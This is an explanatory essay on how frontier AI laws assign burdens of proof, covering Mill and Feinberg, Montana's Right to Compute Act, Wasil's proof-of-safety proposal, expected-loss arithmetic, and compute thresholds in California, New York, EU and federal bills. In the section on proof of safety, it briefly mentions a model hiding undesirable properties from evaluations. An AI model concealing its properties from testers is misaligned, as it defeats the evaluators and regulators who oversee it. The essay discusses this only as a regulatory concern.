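# Intermediate burdens of proof in frontier AI regulation

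## What a burden of proof decides, and the two ends of the range

A burden of proof is a rule about who must show what before a decision can go one way or the other. In frontier AI regulation, it settles whether a developer may build or release a model while the model's dangers remain uncertain. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws usually identify one by the computing power used to train it, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A law might cover every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition that included models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone had shown that they do. It included them because many of the precautions it proposed have to begin before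 anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities.

Suppose a company has trained such a model and wants to release it. Its staff have tested whether the model helps people without scientific training plan a biological attack. Volunteers who used the model did somewhat better on the test tasks than volunteers who had only a search engine, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. Neither the company's scientists nor the government's can tell from these results whether the model is dangerous. The company can release the model if the law requires the government to prove danger, but not if the law requires the company to prove safety. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

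The phrase "burden of proof" covers four things that a drafter has to settle separately. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward, and a party that fails to do so loses the point without a hearing on it. In the example, meeting this burden meant paying for the volunteers and giving them access to the model. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses when the evidence leaves the matter undecided. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be, for example "more likely than not" or "clear and convincing". The fourth is what must be shown, which may be actual harm, a risk of harm, or a lack of care on the developer's part.

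The higher the standard of proof, the more it matters who carries the burden of persuasion. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the model is dangerous, and let s be the standard of proof, written as a probability of one half or more. (Courts and agencies seldom use numbers, but the logic is the same.) If the state carries the burden, it can stop the model only when p is greater than s. If the developer carries it, the model can be released only when 1 − p is greater than s, which means p is less than 1 − s. When p lies between 1 − s and s, the model is therefore released if the state carries the burden and blocked if the developer does. At "more likely than not", s is 0.5 and that range is the single point where the evidence is evenly balanced. At a standard of 95 percent, the range runs from 5 percent to 95 percent, so the choice of who carries the burden decides nearly every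 contested release.

Changing what must be shown can matter as much. Suppose the scientists put the chance that the model would enable an attack at one in ten. The state loses if it has to prove that the model would enable an attack, but it may well win on the same evidence if it has to prove only a serious risk, since a one-in-ten chance of something that bad is a serious risk. If the question is lack of care, the probability of an attack still matters, but the dispute is largely about whether the company ran the tests and installed the safeguards that a careful company would have.

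### The presumption of liberty

At one end of the range, people may act as they please until those who want to restrict them justify doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberals from Locke to Rawls have held some version of this presumption. Its best-known statement is in Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill wrote that the accuser in a murder case must prove guilt, that whoever maintains that the siege of Troy took place must produce evidence, and that in practical matters the burden likewise lies on "those who are against liberty". Under that rule, defenders of inequality between the sexes would have to produce positive evidence and meet the strictest standard, and they would lose if any doubt remained. The passage sets the burdens of production and persuasion, and the standard of proof, at their most demanding for the side that wants the restriction.

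Writers in this tradition disagree about what that side has to show. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill thought a definite risk of damage to others was enough to bring conduct under law or morality, but that society had to put up with injuries that were "merely contingent". The American philosopher Joel Feinberg asked for less than Mill, and for much less than proof. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), he wrote that the state always has a relevant reason to prohibit something if there are reasonable grounds for thinking the prohibition necessary to prevent harm to others, or an unreasonable risk of harm. He did not claim that this reason is always conclusive.

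American courts generally presume that a statute is constitutional and leave the challenger to show otherwise. In *Restoring the Lost Constitution* (2004), the libertarian law professor Randy Barnett argued that the government should instead have to show that a law restricting liberty is necessary and proper. *A Libertarian Constitution*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, explained that courts would strike down laws that failed this test. Griffin (2005), a constitutional scholar, traced the proposal to Barnett's reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause, the Ninth Amendment, and the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of privileges or immunities. Barnett's proposal concerns how courts should behave, and it describes only a small part of what they do now.

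The presumption matters most when the evidence does not settle the question. Feinberg (1973), in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, discussed obscene books, where studies of a link to antisocial behaviour had been inconclusive. He reasoned that if harm to others is the only ground for a ban, the books stay legal. The American Civil Liberties Union took that position and was willing to change it if evidence of harm accumulated. The company with the undecided model would win by the same reasoning. One weakness of the comparison is that a society can correct a mistake about books later with modest harm, while evidence that a weapon is dangerous may arrive only when the catastrophe happens.

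The case for putting the burden on the state starts with the people who would lose from a mistaken restriction. Mill's example in *On Liberty* was the sale of poisons, which people want for useful purposes as well as for murder. A restriction cannot affect the murderers without affecting everyone else, and he thought it infringed the buyer's liberty more than the seller's. A general-purpose model has far more kinds of buyer than poison did. Most of those who would lose from a delay, such as patients or small businesses, will never appear before a regulator because they do not know what they are missing. If the burden is on the state, it has to account for their losses before imposing them.

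Officials also make mistakes. Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it usually "interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Essential Scholars' *The Essential John Stuart Mill* (2023) connects this remark with the problem of knowing what is best for another person. Mill was writing about choices that affect only the chooser, so the remark applies only partly to a product that might injure strangers. His warning about preventive powers applies better. He pointed out that nearly every lawful activity makes some crime easier, so a government that may act before a crime occurs can describe nearly anything as a danger. Officials also have their own interests. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will have to answer for it in public, while one who blocks a harmless model will seldom hear from the people who would have used it.

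Proving a negative is also difficult, and Mill complained that his opponents demanded it of him. A single convincing demonstration can show that a model is dangerous, but to show that it is safe, the developer would have to rule out every route to serious harm that any user might find, including routes nobody has thought of. It therefore seems fair to ask for proof from those who claim the model is dangerous, since they can in principle supply it.

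Mill's writings nevertheless protect an AI developer less than his famous sentence about liberty suggests. He regarded trade as a social act within society's jurisdiction, and he defended free trade on the separate ground that it produces cheaper and better goods. In another of his examples, a man wants to cross a bridge. If the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back. If there is only a risk of harm, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. The man is risking his own life, but the people a biological attack would kill have made no such choice. When a model's safety is uncertain, a presumption of liberty gives the developer and its customers the benefit of the doubt and leaves those people to bear the risk.

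### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana wrote a version of the presumption into law when Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025. The act's central rule is that government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources, and so infringe rights to property and free expression, must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to a law. The act defines computational resources to include machine learning and government actions to include tests and permits, so a Montana scheme for licensing frontier models would very likely have to meet this standard.

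The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of persuasion on the government. Like Barnett's test, the rule requires the government to justify the restriction, by showing an interest "of the highest order" that no less restrictive means could achieve. The legislators named four interests that qualify: making AI-controlled critical infrastructure adopt a risk policy, dealing with fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and abating nuisances from data centre buildings. The list is open-ended, so a state lawyer could argue that preventing mass-casualty attacks also qualifies, and a court would surely be receptive. Necessity would be harder to show. The act sets no numerical standard of proof and leaves open how likely a catastrophe must be before a restriction counts as necessary. An agency that wanted to hold back the undecided model would have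 to demonstrate necessity from test results that provide very little evidence.

Even this law puts some duties on users of AI. An organisation that lets a critical AI system control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But this duty arises only after deployment, and the definition of a critical system excludes tools that converse in natural language under a use policy forbidding unlawful content, which would exempt many chatbots. The act's limits on regulation also bind only state and local government. The Montana Code Annotated (2025) places the rule, under *Right to compute*, in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property, and Congress remains free to regulate.

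### Proof of safety

At the other end of the range, a developer must show that its model is acceptably safe before it acts. Wasil (2023) argued for this default in *Shifting the burden of proof*. He objected to a habit he saw among people who work on model evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities) of treating a model as safe if the tests find nothing alarming. He wanted developers to present evidence of safety to a government or government-approved body for review.

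One of his reasons is that developers hold most of the information. They know how they trained the model, have the fullest access to it and can pay for the best testers, while an independent auditor is likely to have less money and less familiarity with the system. A rule that makes the auditor find the danger puts the burden of production on the party least able to meet it. It also gives the developer a reason not to look too hard, because a test that nobody runs cannot count against release. This is a strong argument about who should produce evidence, but a weaker one about who should lose if the evidence, honestly produced, is still inconclusive.

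Wasil answered that question by considering the size and permanence of the possible harm. He weighed the destruction or permanent disempowerment of humanity against the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner, and concluded in favour of caution. The reasoning also applies to less extreme harms. Keating, a scholar of American accident law, argues that it is reasonable to take greater precautions against severe and irreparable injuries than against mild ones that money can repair. Damages paid afterwards cannot help people who have died. Anderljung and colleagues emphasised that AI is also irreversible in another way, because capabilities can spread rapidly once a model is released, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

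Testing may also miss the danger. Wasil thought it plausible that evaluations would never reliably detect all the serious risks, particularly if a model had an incentive to hide its undesirable properties. The state may therefore struggle to prove that a model is dangerous, just as a developer may struggle to prove that it is not. A presumption of liberty assumes that a real danger can be demonstrated in time. If it can't, the state's failure to demonstrate one is weak evidence of safety.

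Finally, there are precedents for this end of the range. In the United States, a pharmaceutical company must run trials, document the risks and wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug before selling it. The operator of a nuclear power reactor also needs a licence and must make the safety case itself. Some of Wasil's readers doubted that the FDA was a good model, because it has at times kept effective and fairly safe medicines from patients. At this end of the range, protecting third parties from possible harm typically means that the developer pays for the evidence and loses revenue while it waits, and would-be users go without the product.

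A commenter on the proposal raised a sharper objection. Wasil had mentioned in a note research on what evidence would show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a model is safe, and had acknowledged that there were no concrete answers yet. The commenter replied that a requirement to prove safety, taken literally, is a ban on AI development, because no one knows how to prove a model safe or even what such a proof would look like. The commenter added that the requirement might do little for safety if read loosely, because regulators might accept a proof thousands of pages long that only firms with large compliance departments could write, or might demand proof of something narrow and checkable, such as that a model never produces a certain slur.

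The objection is right about the literal rule. By the earlier arithmetic, requiring developers to prove safety with near certainty stops every model with more than a very small probability of danger, and in 2023 nobody could get the probability that low for a frontier model. But the objection is to the standard of proof, and a lower standard could still meet Wasil's core demand that developers supply evidence for someone else to review. The FDA, for example, approves medicines with serious side effects when it judges that the benefits outweigh them. Another reader suggested the term "burden of evidence" instead, which comes close to separating production from persuasion. The second half of the commenter's argument is harder to answer. Drug trials measure outcomes in patients, and regulators have had decades to agree on which outcomes count. Until there is comparable agreement about AI models,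 developers won't know what to submit even under a lower standard, and a regulator with discretion over what to require could make the rule almost anything, from a formality to the ban the commenter feared.

### Why lawmakers settle in between

Both pure rules work tolerably well when good evidence is easy to get and badly when it is scarce, as it is for frontier models. Under the presumption of liberty, the state may never learn enough to meet its burden, because the developer holds the facts. Under proof of safety, the developer may have no accepted way to meet its own burden. In either case, most decisions would follow from the default, and one group would bear nearly all the consequences of the uncertainty. Anderljung and colleagues, who considered options from voluntary certification to licences for deployment and perhaps development, warned both that regulation could stifle innovation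 and that it could move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

Mill had already proposed a middle course for poisons. He rejected a rule that every buyer should need a doctor's certificate, which would make legitimate purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. He accepted warning labels and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He called this "preappointed evidence", a phrase from Bentham, because the law allows the sale but ensures that there will be evidence to examine if harm follows. Feinberg was less hopeful about licensing, another compromise, for activities that are usually harmless but sometimes dangerous. He noted that it avoids the faults of blanket permission and blanket prohibition but often has severe difficulties of its own.

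American politics pushes in the same direction, because neither camp can easily get everything it wants. ABC News's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that more states were regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to. A bipartisan House draft bill, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would give something to each side. It would require large developers to take steps to address catastrophic risks and disclose them, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Such a disclosure duty places part of the burden of production on developers without making them prove safety.

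Lawmakers can choose among several such designs and combine them. Thresholds of compute, spending or capability limit a duty to the developers most likely to pose a severe risk. Under a rebuttable presumption, a simple fact, such as the size of a training run, establishes a conclusion that stands until the other side brings enough evidence against it. Notification duties require developers to hand over information but leave the state with the burden of justifying any restriction. If-then commitments specify in advance that if a model shows a stated capability, the developer must apply certain safeguards or stop. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions, which a court usually judges after someone has been hurt. Under outside verification, a body other than the developer or the state assesses the developer's evidence. Emergency stop powers let the government halt a model when waiting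 for a full hearing would be too dangerous.

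## Pricing the two errors before choosing a rule

A regulator deciding about an uncertain model can make two mistakes. Wrongful release is allowing the release of a model that is in fact dangerous, and wrongful restraint is stopping or delaying one that is safe enough. No rule on burdens of proof avoids both, so anyone drafting one needs at least a rough idea of how much harm each mistake would do and who would bear it.

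### The break-even probability

Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous (the p of the earlier arithmetic). Let H be the harm a dangerous model would do after release, and V the value people would lose if the regulator held back a safe one. Release has an expected cost of qH, because the harm occurs only if the model is dangerous. Holding the model back has an expected cost of (1 − q)V, because restraint is a mistake only if the model is safe. Release is therefore the cheaper choice when qH is less than (1 − q)V, which rearranges to:

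q < V / (V + H)

A dangerous model may also be useful, so H should be net of the model's benefits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derived the same rule in terms of odds. A developer should deploy when the odds of danger are below 1/L, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay.

The break-even probability of danger depends only on the ratio of H to V. It is 50 percent if the two are equal, about 9 percent if H is ten times V, and about 0.1 percent if H is a thousand times V. If the harm would be only a tenth of the value lost by holding back a safe model, the rule favours release even when the model is 90 percent likely to be dangerous.

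American civil courts nonetheless use 50 percent for most disputes. Kaplow (2012), a Harvard law professor, suspected in *Burden of Proof* that much of the figure's appeal comes from being a natural focal point, with no obvious rival except 0 and 100. He pointed out that nobody would choose medical treatments this way. A doctor wants to be almost certain before ordering a risky and expensive procedure, but may recommend a cheap vitamin that will probably do nothing. Similarly, an examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary motorist. Kaplow concluded that when the law permits or forbids future conduct, as with licences and drug approvals, the right probability "could be anything", because it depends on the harms and benefits at stake.

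He analysed penalties for past conduct separately, in terms of how many harmful acts the prospect of a penalty deters and how many harmless ones it discourages. Decisions about releasing models also have some of these effects, since a developer that expects a refusal may never build the model, just as a pharmaceutical company may abandon research on a drug it doubts will be approved. A full estimate of V would include useful models that nobody builds for this reason.

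The break-even rule also makes it less important who carries the burden of persuasion. If H is fifty times V, the break-even is about 2 percent. A rule requiring the state to show only a 2 percent probability of danger would then stop the same models as a rule requiring developers to show a 98 percent probability of safety, apart from exact ties. But legal standards seldom let the party with the burden win on less than "more likely than not". Lawmakers who want a threshold far below 50 percent therefore usually have to put the burden on the developer, or ask the state to prove only a serious risk.

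### An invented release

In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model that has a 2 percent probability of being dangerous. A dangerous model would do $20 billion of harm to third parties. Holding back a safe model would cost the developer $100 million and its users $300 million, for a total of $400 million. The developer is liable for any harm but can pay at most $2 billion.

The break-even probability of danger is $400 million divided by $20.4 billion, or 1.96 percent. The model's probability is 2 percent, so holding it back is slightly cheaper. Releasing it without a test has an expected cost of $400 million (2 percent of $20 billion), and holding it back has an expected cost of $392 million (98 percent of $400 million). If the probability were 1.9 percent, release would be cheaper.

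The total expected loss is similar whether the model is released ($400 million) or withheld ($392 million), but the choice greatly changes who bears it. If the model is released, the developer's expected loss is $40 million, because it never pays more than $2 billion, and the victims bear the other $360 million. If the model is withheld, the developer's expected loss is $98 million, its users' is $294 million, and the potential victims lose nothing.

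### What a liable developer would choose

If the law left the decision to the developer and relied on lawsuits to make it careful, the developer would release, since it expects to lose $40 million by releasing and $98 million by waiting. Its private break-even probability is $100 million divided by $2.1 billion, or 4.8 percent, well over twice the figure for society.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) explained the gap. In his model, a party facing liability spends on precautions until further spending would cost more than it saves in expected damages. Expected damages are the probability of an accident, times the probability that someone sues, times the smaller of the harm and the party's assets, so harm beyond its assets doesn't affect its choice. If victims of the hypothetical AI model could trace their injuries to it only half the time,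 the developer's break-even would rise to about 9 percent.

Shavell's model counts only the cost of precautions and the expected harm. It omits an opposite distortion, which arises because the invented developer would receive only a quarter of the value its AI model creates. If the developer could pay the full $20 billion, it would bear all of the harm for a quarter of the benefit, so its break-even would fall to 0.5 percent and it would hold back some models that should be released. The two distortions cancel if the developer can pay exactly $5 billion, but there is no reason to expect a real company's assets to match the required figure.

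Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator does not know how much harm each party could do, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the riskier ones. Combining regulation with liability is often best, because liability induces the riskier parties to do more than the standard requires, and the regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability. But if parties' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation.

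*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The developer's better knowledge of its model favours liability. But a catastrophe could exceed the assets of even a very large company, and investigators might never establish which model an attacker had used. Liability is therefore better suited to a model's everyday harms than to the disasters that motivate controls on its release.

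### Testing before deciding

Now suppose that a test costing $10 million to run catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Of a thousand models like the invented one, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. The test would flag 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous (16 out of 114). Of the 886 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or 0.45 percent. Since 14 percent is far above the break-even and 0.45 percent is far below it, the regulator should hold back a model that fails and allow the release of one that passes.

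Under that policy, the expected harm from dangerous models that slip through is $80 million, and the expected loss from safe models held back is $39 million. Adding the price of the test brings the total to about $129 million, roughly a third of the cost of either decision without the test. This total is the cost of uncertainty, which includes the expected losses from both errors and the cost of gathering evidence, no matter who bears them. The table shows who bears each part, assuming that the developer pays for the test and that victims always sue.

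| Expected cost, $ million | Developer | Users | Victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | 40 | 0 | 360 | 400 |
| Hold back untested | 98 | 294 | 0 | 392 |
| Test, and release only after a pass | 28 | 29 | 72 | 129 |

Each of the three groups does better than it would under the decision that hurts it most, though the victims would still prefer a refusal. The developer would buy this test voluntarily, because it lowers the developer's expected cost from $40 million to $28 million. But the developer would pay no more than about $22 million, while the test is worth up to $273 million to everyone combined. If the test cost $50 million, the developer would skip it and release the model. If victims could sue successfully only half the time, the developer would not pay even the original $10 million. This adds to Wasil's case for making developers produce the evidence.

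The saving depends on the test flagging dangerous and safe models at different rates. If it flags both equally often, the probability of danger is 2 percent after either a flag or a pass, and the $10 million spent on the test is wasted. Kaur makes the same point about attempts to provoke harmful behaviour: if a method succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones, its failure on a particular model is no evidence either way. Real tests for rare and catastrophic harms may not be much better. With an uninformative test, the expected losses from the two decisions in the invented case would still differ by only $8 million, which is too little for anyone's estimates to establish, so the default would determine the decision. The expected loss would be about $400 million either way, borne mostly by victims under a presumption in favour of release and mostly by users under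 a presumption against it.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) reaches a related result using signal detection theory, a statistical method for choosing how much evidence should trigger a response. When the evidence cannot distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones, the decision to stop or proceed depends only on the ratio of the expected losses from the two errors. When the evidence can partly distinguish them and the expected losses are fairly close, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring, for example through a regulator-supervised trial of limited length and scale.

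Limited release is another way to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) modelled a laboratory that could release a new model publicly or give it first to people defending computer systems. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of runs across the simulated model upgrades. Limited release lets some users benefit while attackers are still using the previous generation, so it can reduce H without giving up all of V.

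### When nobody can estimate q or H

A real regulator may not have the numbers that the invented case supplies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate such numbers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of cyberattacker, they multiplied the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm that would have occurred without AI. They started from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime losses, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many other inputs were their own judgments. They found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support any figure.

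Yet they concluded that, across that whole interval, public access to a model that could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish would add more than $1 billion a year in expected harm. Whether access limited to trusted users would be acceptable depended on their assumptions. A regulator could rely on the first finding without accepting any particular estimate of the total.

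In the invented case, the estimates can be similarly far off without changing the decision. With the other figures unchanged, holding back a flagged model and releasing one that passes is right for any H between about $2.5 billion and $88 billion. With H at $20 billion, this rule is right for any initial q between about 0.25 percent and 8.3 percent. Officials who disagreed by a factor of thirty about the harm could still agree on what to do with each result. If H were above $88 billion, even a pass would not justify release, so running this test would waste $10 million.

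In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) recommended this kind of reasoning when experts can put limits on a quantity but cannot say where within them it lies. His example was a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting even if no one can assign probabilities within that range. He acknowledged that the method fails when the range is too wide, as when a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from nothing to $900 billion. He argued that treating every possibility as equally likely would not help, because that assumption is arbitrary.

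Some of the difficulty comes from overlooking that H and V should measure the difference that release makes, which depends on what people could obtain without it. If attackers can already download a comparable model from another country, withholding this one may prevent little harm while depriving defenders of a useful tool. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposed that a release memorandum list the groups affected, estimate each one's chance of getting access with and without release, and name the events that should reopen the decision, such as the publication of new foreign models.

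A regulator who approves a model when H is fifty times V has acted as if q were below 2 percent, even if the regulator declined to estimate q. Kaplow thought it would be harmful to let discomfort about prior probabilities influence decisions on future conduct, since a doctor reading a test result would never ignore how common the disease is. Sunstein cautioned that a choice can imply a probability without giving anyone a good reason to believe it. He noted that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about risk. The best use of the formula is probably to make officials state their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

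### Irreversible harm and the precautionary principle

Another objection is that averages are a poor guide to irreversible disasters. The usual alternative is the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy, but it has more than twenty definitions. Kaivanto separates them by strength. Under the weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. This form leaves open who carries the burden of proof, while the stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts it on whoever proposes the activity. A still stronger version from 2002 would forbid the activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Taken literally, that requires certainty, a higher standard than criminal courts use. Under the break-even rule, it makes sense only if V is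 zero or H is unlimited.

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. For example, a regulator who holds back a model that would have found flaws in hospital software leaves those flaws for attackers. This is a convincing objection to considering the risks on only one side, but it does not rule out giving extra weight to the worst risks.

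The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version, which Sunstein examined in his 2024 article. It uses the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner illustrated the rule with a choice between two gambles whose odds are unknown. One either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second. Following John Rawls, Gardiner limited the rule to cases where reliable probabilities are missing, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the chooser cares little about the gains given up. He added that the threat must be realistic.

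Sunstein did not think maximin irrational in such cases. His main doubt about applying it to AI was that eliminating every worst case would also sacrifice extraordinary improvements in health, safety and income. He observed that earlier writers' examples of good cases for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly dated. An article in Lawfare, by contrast, described AI as a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin. Both sides can accept that the potential harm is terrible and the probabilities are unknown, but they differ over how much society would give up by being cautious. That depends on the precaution, since a $10 million test would sacrifice very little and an indefinite ban could sacrifice a great deal.

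A similar dispute has arisen over international law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar McGinnis, who saw "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks because of the benefits regulation would obstruct. The paper replies that the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures, and a measure can be cost-effective without passing a cost-benefit test. That is correct, but cost-effectiveness only identifies the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection. Someone still has to choose the level, which is hard to do sensibly without considering what people would lose.

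Irreversibility can enter the formula in two ways. A regulator who holds a model back can usually release it later, so V should include only the loss from the delay. If waiting three months for better evidence would cost $100 million in total, the break-even in the invented case would fall from 1.96 percent to 0.5 percent. People may also regard one enormous disaster as worse than many small losses with the same total. Counting H at twice its dollar value would instead lower the break-even from 1.96 percent to about 1 percent.

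Neither adjustment works for human extinction. If H has no finite value, the break-even is zero, so release is forbidden at any probability of danger above zero. If the model might also prevent an extinction, V has no finite value either and the formula gives no answer. For cases without usable probabilities, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and what people would lose by guarding against it. Answering those questions takes a lot of judgment, but a regulator can at least try.

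### Liberty and expected loss

Some people object to this exercise because they do not think liberty should be traded against expected losses. Kaivanto calls such commitments protected values, meaning that their holders refuse to exchange them for any amount of something else. They appear on both sides of the AI debate. Safety is a protected value in the strongest versions of the precautionary principle, as is the freedom to experiment in the strongest versions of the rival innovation principle. Kaivanto concludes that the strong versions give incompatible guidance, while the weak versions can coexist because each takes both kinds of error into account.

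The objection has force in the invented case. An expected saving of $8 million looks like a poor reason to override a company's freedom by blocking it on a 2 percent suspicion. But the potential victims could also claim a right not to be exposed to an expected loss of $360 million so that strangers can have a better product. Feinberg's liberal principle allowed the state to act against an unreasonable risk of harm to others, and it is hard to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without comparing what each side stands to lose.

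The calculation can also include an argument from liberty. Kaplow noted that a demanding standard of proof makes it harder for a government to use the law against its political opponents. Such a standard can be worthwhile even if it lets some harmful conduct continue, though applying it to every case has drawbacks and officials' improper motives are hard to detect. A government could similarly abuse the power to withhold permission for AI models by punishing a company that had criticised it. A drafter could therefore add this risk to V.

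In the invented case, that addition would easily tip the decision on the untested model, where only $8 million separates the two choices. The gap is much larger for a flagged model, whose 14 percent probability of danger makes the expected harm from release about $2.8 billion, against $344 million from holding it back. Release would be right only if V were at least about $3.3 billion, so the freedom to release would have to add about $2.9 billion to the commercial value already counted. A legislator may still think that liberty requires allowing release, but nine-tenths of the expected harm would fall on victims whom the developer could not compensate.

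## Deciding who is covered: compute, spending and capability thresholds

The calculations for the invented release started from an estimate of how likely the model was to be dangerous. Most AI models never receive such an estimate, so a law has to specify which developers must produce one. It usually sets a threshold, a measured level of computing power, spending or capability at which a duty begins. Developers above the threshold must pay for tests, reports or audits even if their models turn out to be harmless. The law requires nothing of developers below it, and the public bears the risk from their models.

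With the same $10 million test and stakes, testing is cheaper than releasing the model untested only if the probability of danger is at least about 0.3 percent, so the threshold for coverage should be roughly there.

Models below that probability can still do harm. Among a thousand models that each have a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, one would be dangerous on average, for an expected harm of $20 billion. Testing them would be a waste, because the regulator would release even a flagged model, which would have only a 0.8 percent chance of being dangerous. Exempting them is cheaper, but the harm would fall on strangers, and the developer responsible could pay at most $2 billion of the $20 billion.

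A statute can't refer to a 0.3 percent probability of danger, because nobody can measure one reliably. It needs a proxy, and any proxy will look somewhat arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, observed that the same is true of setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour rather than 66, and governments set speed limits anyway. The two researchers, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), were commenting on a draft report that California's governor had requested. They wanted a measure that follows the risk closely, is hard to evade and makes clear to companies whether the law applies to them. Ideally, a developer could also know the answer before training begins, and an official could check it easily. No available measure does well on all of these counts.

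### The lines in law and in Congress

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that no model on the market had crossed it at the time. The first to do so was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025.

California's legislature used the figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered only models that had also cost at least $100 million in computing. The governor vetoed it. A later California law, SB 53, kept the compute threshold and reserved its strictest duties for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million compute-cost floor and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions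 and adopted California's language. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also matched California. These laws fit a pattern described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which found that modest state bills resembling existing industry practice had become law while the most demanding ones had failed.

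The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can contest this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

The main tiered proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a House bill led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It defines a frontier developer by the American compute threshold, then adds tests of revenue and AI spending.

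| Law or bill | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Law |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Law, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | 10^26 FLOP | None | Bill |
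| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Bill |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new frontier model when deploying it, and report serious safety incidents. A large developer would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. A very large developer would also hire a licensed outside body to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

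A company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. A start-up that had spent $3 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model. The federal and state tests would also classify some companies differently. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $500 million on AI over three years would face California's strictest duties but only the lightest federal ones. Since the bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency and audits, that company would probably have fewer obligations than it does now.

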